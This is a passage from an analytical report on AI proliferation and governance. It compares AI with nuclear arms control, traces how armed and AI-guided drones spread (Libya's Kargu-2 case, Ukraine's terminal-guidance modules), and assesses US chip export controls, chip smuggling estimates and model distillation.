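Even nuclear weapons programmes may be getting harder to detect. Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. They assume starting values of 20 for hiding and 50 for finding, to reflect the view that detectors are ahead today. The shapes of the two curves are more useful than these values. AI tools improve continuously because companies profit from them, whereas inspectors have tended to improve in bursts after a scandal, as they did after Iraq. If that pattern holds, detectors could lose their lead between scandals.

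Politics also limits the comparison. Hatz reports the argument that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were equally vulnerable and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A 1946 American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control had failed, largely because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. China could easily see a limit on AI training the same way while American companies are ahead.

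The nuclear precedent fails altogether when it comes to copying. Hatz cites the point that releasing a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear parallel. The closest match in the table is biological weapons, where the material also reproduces itself, and governments have banned those with no means of checking compliance. Nuclear inspectors could act late and still be effective. They missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s, but after the 1991 war they found the equipment and destroyed it. If a dangerous model had been freely downloadable for even a week, inspectors would have nothing comparable to destroy.

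## The spread of autonomous weapons while the talks went on

The hardware and software of an autonomous drone spread in different ways. Somebody has to manufacture each airframe and explosive charge, as with a landmine, but anyone who has the target-recognition software can copy it. Since the Geneva talks began in 2014, outsiders have kept fairly good records of who has the hardware but very poor records of who has the software.

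### From three owners to more than fifty

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that 18 more countries had obtained them by 2019. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, put the number of operators at 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) and lists 54 in *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones are large reusable aircraft, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, that a crew on the ground normally flies by remote control.

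China was the first big supplier, selling to 11 of the 18 countries that first acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Turkey then took over much of the market, and 24 countries have received their first armed drones from it since the start of 2021. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The ability to make the drones is spreading too. Saudi Arabia has agreed to co-produce a large Turkish model, Turkey signed a contract in May 2026 for a joint factory in Kazakhstan, and a plant to assemble Israeli drones opened in Serbia that September.

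Loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it, have also spread. They date from the late 1980s, but according to CNAS they attracted wide interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenian forces in 2020.

Armed groups mostly get their best drones from friendly governments. Iran has supplied one-way attack drones to Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Others improvise, and Paterson and Khalil (2026) find in *The ungoverned sky* that domestic extremists are including drones in their attack plots, inspired by the battlefield. These drones are not necessarily autonomous. The basic version of Iran's Shahed flies to coordinates that a person has entered, so a group that receives Shaheds gains long range but not a weapon that chooses its own target.

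### What the counts leave out

The totals vary widely with the definition. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) put the number of states with armed drones at almost a dozen. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) put it at more than 30, but included states still developing them. The Australian Army Research Centre writes that more than 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 and that 118 have them "today". Seventy-odd countries can't have bought their first armed drone in two years, so the two figures must count different things.

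| Source | What gets a drone into the count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues | It carries weapons | 21 states by 2019 |
| Drone Wars UK | It carries weapons, is fairly large and is reusable | 54 states in November 2026 |
| CNAS | It is military-grade, whether armed or not, and somebody transferred it | 633 transfers, 1995 to September 2023 |

None of these criteria concerns who or what picks the target, so none of the three measures how many states have autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK also deliberately excludes one-way drones, which makes its list consistent but omits most of the drones to which armies have been adding AI.

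An observer can't tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. A pilot can fly a small quadcopter with a camera and a cheap processor all the way to the target, or mark a target and let the software fly the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. The software can also point out likely targets and wait for the pilot to approve one, or it can search an area and attack whatever matches its target list. The drone is clearly an autonomous weapon only in the last case, and a software update can be enough to add that capability.

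In Ukraine, the extra hardware for autonomy is a module that clips onto an ordinary drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes one that costs $50 to $100 and fits the most common models. An investigator who finds the wreckage can identify the chip, but would need the software, its settings and the flight log to know whether a person or the software triggered the strike. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, which also prevents neutral investigators from examining it.

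Some autonomous weapons are also much older than the debate. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals without further instruction, was on the export market well before 2014. It fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon better than most of the drones in the news, so a count that started from zero in 2014 would be too low.

### What the UN panel found in Libya

In 2020 Turkey was arming Libya's UN-recognised government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, in breach of a UN arms embargo. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the embargo, reported that drones had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes close to its target. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without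 requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

Two months after publication, reporters noticed the passage, and commentators began to debate whether a robot had autonomously killed a person for the first time. The coverage often overstated the evidence. Aviation Week's headline, *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, presents the attack as fact, while the article's first sentence says only that a drone "may have" done so.

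The panel did establish that Kargu-2s reached Libya, so the proliferation of at least the hardware is documented. It identified the transfer on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible.

The panel's report did not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone without a human decision. Its key sentence says that remotely flown drones "or" autonomous systems such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, "remotely engaged" the retreating forces, without specifying which weapon carried out which attack. The next sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, not how anyone used them on a given day, and the Kargu-2 can run autonomously or under manual control. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, notes in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel does not say for certain that such systems killed people while operating unsupervised.

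An article from The Verge that the ICRC reprinted in its casebook misreports the panel's passage about casualties. The article says Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the attacks, but in the panel's text those words refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems that the drones were destroying.

The claim also rests on a single confidential source, according to Aviation Week. The footnote citing that source comes at the end of a long paragraph, directly after a sentence about electronic jamming, so it isn't clear that the source was speaking about the Kargu-2. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, although STM's website had described the Kargu-2 as using AI to identify a target in autonomous mode. Neither statement is strong evidence, because companies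 have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do and a legal reason to understate it after a scandal. A dataset of autonomous attacks should list the Libyan case as "unconfirmed".

### AI guidance in the Russia-Ukraine war

The evidence from Ukraine is far better and mostly concerns terminal guidance. The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video link. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

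With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target from outside the jammed area, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. The software then follows the target and steers towards it, so jamming the link no longer helps the defender. One widely used system can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour.

CSIS, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that this kind of guidance raises the strike success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are at least consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 percent success rate (1 ÷ 0.12) and between one and two at 75 percent.

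These figures, including the 80 percent hit rate, are rough estimates from people who make or use the product, not measurements from a controlled trial. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but its own ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight. Very skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, so their gain would be closer to double. A strike also counts as a success if the drone arrives within a reasonable distance of the intended spot, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Still, it is hard to doubt that the modules help, since armies at war kept buying them.

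| Date | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine starts buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it builds |
| June 2025 | Both armies are adding limited machine learning to new drones, but fully AI-powered drones have not arrived |
| 2025 | Short-range FPV drones get AI targeting on a large scale |
| Spring 2026 | Fixed-wing drones with AI targeting begin constant attacks on Russian supply convoys, up to about 240 kilometres behind the front |
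| September 2026 | AI recognises targets but can't yet fully replace the operator |

The June 2025 entry comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The next two come from Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), and the last comes from UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones a year, but production totals don't show how many carry the guidance.

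In early 2025, CSIS found that people still decided when to attack and that autonomy in the strict sense was not yet on the battlefield. Most of what has spread since is software that completes an attack a person has chosen. Ukraine's long-range drones come closer to strict autonomy. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), they switch to autonomous control for the final approach, and the onboard AI then analyses live video to identify military equipment. If two trucks are parked side by side, the software may well select which one to hit.

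McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees the war as accelerating a race towards full autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial Nvidia processor. But this account comes from Russia's enemy, and a captured processor shows only what a drone could run. Headlines aren't reliable evidence either. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda published a report titled "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", but its opening quotation describes AI that spots a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it, so a person could still be giving the order to attack.

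### Why states buy drones

Researchers have studied the demand for armed drones separately from the Geneva talks. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) used the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones to compare the effects of a state's interest in having them and its capacity to get them. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were also more likely to develop armed drone programmes than regimes in between, and technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated models.

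The later spread of armed drones shows how much suppliers matter. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied the years 1994 to 2019 and found that regime type made no significant difference until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. They attribute this change to China's entry into the export market, which removed an obstacle that had affected autocracies more than democracies. Nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies when they first bought, according to Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a reprint of the 2020 article.

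States that wanted status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. Drone Wars UK suspects that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan bought their drones for prestige.

The United States had sold very few armed drones because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China is not a member of the regime, though it says it follows the guidelines. CNAS concludes that American restraint opened the market to China and Turkey. Restraint probably did shift sales to those two countries, but some of their buyers might have had armed drones sooner if Washington had been selling from the start.

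Suppliers outside the Missile Technology Control Regime explain only part of the spread, because Turkey has been a member since 1997. Its TB2 drone carries about 150 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram threshold for the regime's strictest rule, so Turkey could export it without breaking its commitments. Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) attributes the drone's popularity to its price and battlefield record. A treaty that included every exporter would have had the same gap if it had used the same threshold.

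### Did supporters of a treaty buy fewer?

No dataset matches states' positions in Geneva with their holdings of autonomous weapons. A rough substitute is to compare the Drone Wars UK list with Human Rights Watch's list of the 30 states that had called for a ban by August 2020, and with the 2023 vote in the General Assembly's First Committee.

| Group | Operate large armed drones in November 2026 | Share |
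|---|---|---|
| Called for a ban by August 2020 | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| All other states | 46 of about 166 | 28% |
| Voted for the 2023 resolution | At most 44 of 164 | At most 27% |
| Voted against or abstained in 2023 | 9 of 13 | 69% |

Calling for a ban made no visible difference. The eight are Algeria, China (which wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons), Djibouti, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Pakistan. Pakistan was among the first governments to demand a ban, in 2013, and announced its first strike with an armed drone two years later. This is not hypocritical, because a remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon and a state can sincerely want to keep people in charge of the drones it buys.

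The vote gives a very different result. The 13 governments that did not support the resolution included Turkey, China, Iran and Israel, which export drones, and Russia, which was fighting a drone war. Nine of the 13 operate armed drones, and all nine already had them when they voted. This suggests that owning the weapon makes a government wary of rules, but 13 is a small number, and the governments of Mali and Niger had moved close to Moscow, which alone could explain their votes.

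A large weakness of both comparisons is that they count airframes that no plausible treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict. They do so because nobody publishes a comparable list of who has target-selecting software.

### Did any step in Geneva change the pace?

The same list gives an approximate date for most countries' first armed drones, based on delivery, public display or reported use.

| Period | State of the Geneva talks | New operators | Per year |
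|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Informal meetings | 9 | 3.0 |
| 2017–2019 | Expert group, guiding principles | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2020–2022 | Deadlock | 16 | 5.3 |
| 2023–November 2026 | Shared draft text | 17 | About 4.4 |

Four countries had armed drones before 2014. For another four (Germany, Somalia, Spain and Sudan), the date or ownership is too unclear to use.

The order of events doesn't support blaming the stalled talks for the spread, even though the spread was fastest while the talks were deadlocked. The great disappointment of that period was the review conference of December 2021, and at least 12 of the 16 new operators had received or ordered their drones by the end of that month. Twelve of the 16 got their first drones from Turkey, whose exports rose sharply after the TB2's success in Libya and in Azerbaijan's war of 2020. The spread also didn't slow much once delegates had a shared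 draft.

The dates support the same conclusion for AI guidance. Ukraine began buying it in quantity in 2024, while the expert group in Geneva was working on its text and making progress by its own standards. The purchases followed Russian jamming, and nothing in the Geneva talks that year gave Ukraine a reason to start buying.

### Three explanations

Many supporters of a treaty argue that the lack of one let autonomous weapons spread. In 2021 Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* linked the unabated spread of armed drones to an apparent lack of political will for international controls, and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that no dedicated binding instrument governs them. There was no ban to break, but it is harder to say what a treaty would have prevented. If the 2021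 conference had opened negotiations and they had taken three years, the text would have been ready at the end of 2024, and Russia and very probably Ukraine would have stayed out or sought exceptions. A treaty might have helped limit exports to countries at peace, since the landmine ban had its clearest effect on trade.

The war and the low price of parts explain the AI modules much better. Jamming created the need for them, a module costs less than $100, and engineers built much of the software from open-source code. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, even after China banned the sale of key drone components to it. But armies had some choice about how to respond to jamming. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, so it is not a complete substitute for autonomy,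 but a rule against autonomous targeting could have influenced the choice between them.

The stalled talks may be a result of the spread of autonomous weapons as well as a cause of it. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. A government that fears defeat is unlikely to put the other two ahead of survival. The 2023 voting pattern is consistent with this explanation.

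The spread can't have created the main opposition, though, because the United States and Russia were already refusing to negotiate in 2018, years before AI-guided drones reached the front in large numbers. India also fits the theory poorly. It voted against the resolution in 2023 and signed a contract for 31 large American drones in 2024, but no longer voted against the resolution in 2026. Meanwhile, the number of states backing a binding instrument kept growing, and Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes that the growing use of drones in current wars triggered the latest call for a treaty. The spread seems to have hardened some governments' opposition and alarmed other governments, and the consensus rule gives more weight to those opposed.

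On present evidence, war and cheap parts are the main causes of the spread of AI guidance, while for large armed drones the arrival of willing exporters was at least as important. In the exporters' case, the spread of weapons plausibly also hindered the talks, but it probably reinforced an existing deadlock. The evidence that the lack of a treaty caused the spread is the weakest, partly because nobody has seen what would have happened with one.

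Different observations would tell the explanations apart.

| If this is the main cause | Then expect |
|---|---|
| The missing treaty | Governments that had been waiting place orders after a failed session; if some states adopt a ban among themselves, they buy and export less than similar states outside it |
| War and cheap parts | Purchases follow jamming, battlefield success and falling prices, among supporters and opponents of a treaty alike, and slow down after a ceasefire |
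| Opposition caused by the spread | Governments' statements weaken after they buy or begin to export, compared with similar governments that have not yet bought |

Researchers could start on the last row now by coding each government's statements in Geneva by year and adding the date of its first purchase. The other rows need a better unit of count than the airframe. Ukraine has begun to register AI modules as separate items of military equipment, with their own procurement rules. If other armies do the same, analysts could count the modules bought and exported, then ask each government which ones will attack without a person's approval.

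## US chip export controls: limits imposed without an agreement

The processor in an AI-guided drone is cheap and easy to buy, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of far more powerful chips that only a few companies can make. Since October 2022, the United States has used this bottleneck to limit what Chinese AI developers can obtain, without seeking China's agreement. Its export controls are the best available test of whether a few states can slow the spread of AI capabilities without a treaty.

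### Why chips are a point of control

AI progress depends on chips, data and algorithms. Anyone who has the data or algorithms can send a copy, but chips have to be made in a factory. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Only a few companies, such as Taiwan's TSMC, make cutting-edge chips, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

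Almost every advanced chip depends on American design software or factory equipment. The US government therefore claims authority over chips that foreign companies make abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can require a licence before a chip made in Taiwan goes to a buyer in Beijing.

Chip controls affect the training of models and their use on a large scale, but not the copying of finished ones.

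### Four years of rules and reversals

The first controls, on 7 October 2022, stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them a landmark in relations between the two countries. The controls restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data connection and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS concluded that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to The Republic of Agora (2025), and in October 2023 it restricted them too.

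Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but its high memory bandwidth made it good at running trained models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally and converts the totals into H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

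| Chip | When China could buy it | Estimated sales | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The one-year gap in the first rule mattered a great deal because it let China buy H800s legally. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, the basis of its R1 reasoning model, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. That is less than 2 percent of China's legal H800 purchases, although the count excludes chips DeepSeek used for earlier experiments. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the rule's designers relied too much on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

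In December 2024, BIS tightened the controls again and added 140 organisations to its blacklist. Since then, the US government has loosened or withdrawn restrictions almost as often as it has added them.

| Date | Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of advanced chips | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
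| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Lifted in July 2025 |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule: restrictions on blacklisted companies also cover firms they mostly own | Suspended in November 2025 for one year |
| Before 2026 | BIS presumes it will refuse licences for the H200 | Case-by-case decisions since January 2026 |
| June 2026 | Order making Anthropic withdraw two models | Lifted on 1 July 2026 |
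| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

That makes five relaxations in fourteen months. The H200 decision was potentially the largest. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could allow exports of up to a million chips, though ChinaTalk could not confirm any H200 orders when it made its count. A government can both impose and lift an export control much faster than states can negotiate a treaty.

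### Closing the rental route

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could usually rent one in a data centre in another country. In January, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill that would let BIS regulate this remote access directly (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The November rule instead regulates the chips that go into these data centres.

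The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. The five countries' governments had no part in negotiating these limits. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

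Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been almost three times the threshold. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

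The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several linked data centres that operate as one. A Chinese developer could therefore try to rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for running finished models or many small experiments.

BIS justifies the rule partly by the risk of proliferation, warning that advanced AI could help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks. But the rule sorts customers by nationality, so it treats a Chinese company training a translation model much like one training a hacking tool. The only use it exempts is recommendation software of the kind online shops and social media companies use.

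### Why Wassenaar could not do this

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural forum for a shared chip control, but any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block additions to its control lists. Many other members have imposed heavy technology sanctions on Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Russia has had little reason to help them write stricter lists.

Wassenaar was poorly suited to the American aim even before the war. Its founding document says it does not target any state or group of states, whereas the chip controls mainly targeted China. Each member also decides on its own licences, so two members can agree that a machine is sensitive and still disagree about selling it to China. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, let members veto each other's sales to the Soviet bloc, but its members were allies with a common opponent.

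The United States sought cooperation from the few countries that mattered most. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023 after talks with the United States. In September 2024, BIS added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and exempted countries that had adopted equivalent rules. The December 2024 update also offered exemptions, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for aligning their controls with American policy.

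Small groups avoid Russia's veto and can include the few important suppliers. Their weakness is that a capable seller may be outside the group, as North Korea was with the missile control regime. For chips, China is trying to become that seller itself.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Smugglers don't publish their sales, so researchers have to estimate the total from the cases that come to light.

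| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS (2025) combined press reports with a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

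Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways, because a smuggled chip must first leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. The first estimate starts with twelve alleged cases totalling about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 percent of which come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose data centres reportedly hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported.

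Epoch then discounts the allegations for possible errors and scales them up for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If all 280,000 were real and made up 80 percent of the total, smugglers moved 350,000, but if they made up 10 percent, the total would be 2.8 million. Epoch assumes a rate of about 25 percent and, after the discount for errors, arrives at a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The figure in the table combines the two estimates.

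The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch adapted its model of sellers from the CNAS model. A single indictment can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's 2025 figure rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, confirmed the route by tracing 50 shipments of restricted chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, though these were worth only $13.4 million. Smugglers very likely moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but nobody knows whether the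 total was closer to 300,000 or a million.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk adds the smuggled chips to three other sources. Its figures run to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
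| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, also reached about 2.8 million, which would be around a seventh of the world total.

The November 2026 rule addresses the largest source. Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, mainly uses overseas providers to train its models, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

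Other counts also put China far behind. Epoch AI's study of customs records finds that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which tracks who owns the chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time.

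### What developers say, and how far behind they are

Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, was the company's problem. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Moonshot expected to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it lost all its overseas computing. Faisal, summarising the same Reuters reporting, adds that Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model, planned for release that November, might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

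The reports about Moonshot and Z.AI rely on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's forecast concerns a complete cut-off that has not happened. The new rule also can't explain much of the delay to Z.AI's model, which was due in the month the rule took effect. Z.AI must already have been behind schedule, whether from a shortage of chips or for some other reason.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is a more direct measure. Finke uses an average of about seven months from Luke Emberson at Epoch AI, who found that the gap had varied between four and 14 months since 2023. In a famous case at the short end, DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

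Chinese developers had perhaps a seventh of the world's computing power but were about seven months behind, so a country can evidently be short of chips without being years behind in capability. One reason is that copying a known result takes less experimentation than finding it. The shortage more clearly limits how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run at once.

None of this shows how far behind China would have been without the controls. It might have caught up completely, or still trailed by a few months because American companies started earlier and spent more. Supporters and critics of the controls both cite the seven-month gap, which is consistent with either view.

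### Distillation

A developer with few chips can also learn from someone else's model. In distillation, it sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are text, so they don't pass through customs. Training still requires chips, but the developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model.

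On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

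People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible, since DeepSeek and others have published efficiency methods of their own. Distillation probably also helps more with catching up than with taking the lead, because a model that has caught up has no better model to learn from.

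The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government is now clamping down on chips while American developers clamp down on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### Controls on finished models

The United States has also tried to apply export controls to models themselves. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the AI Diffusion Rule covered the parameters of advanced closed models, which are models whose developers do not release the parameters. BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule deleted the category for model parameters.

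On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department unexpectedly used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing programme calls it voluntary.

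The US government kept a leading model off the market for nineteen days, which no summit or treaty has done. This was possible because Anthropic's customers use its models on servers that the company controls. The same order would be useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or against a developer in Beijing. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the programme. Other countries therefore can't copy its thresholds or check whether Washington applies them consistently.

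### The case that controls slow the spread

Supporters of the controls can point to China's low output of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production of AI chips a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that is right, the decision to allow H200 sales matters more for China's computing power over that period than Huawei's production does.

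Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get domestically, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

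This is good evidence that Chinese companies have fewer and worse chips than they want to buy, which is an outcome as earlier chapters define the term. The evidence of impact, meaning a delay in the spread of dangerous capabilities, is much weaker and consists mostly of developers' statements about release dates.

The controls may have the useful side effect of slowing proliferation to other states and private groups. Moonshot and Z.AI both publish their models' parameters, so a delay at either company could also delay when others can download a given capability. But American and European companies publish open-weight models too, and nobody designed the chip rules to slow proliferation in this way.

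### The case that they backfire

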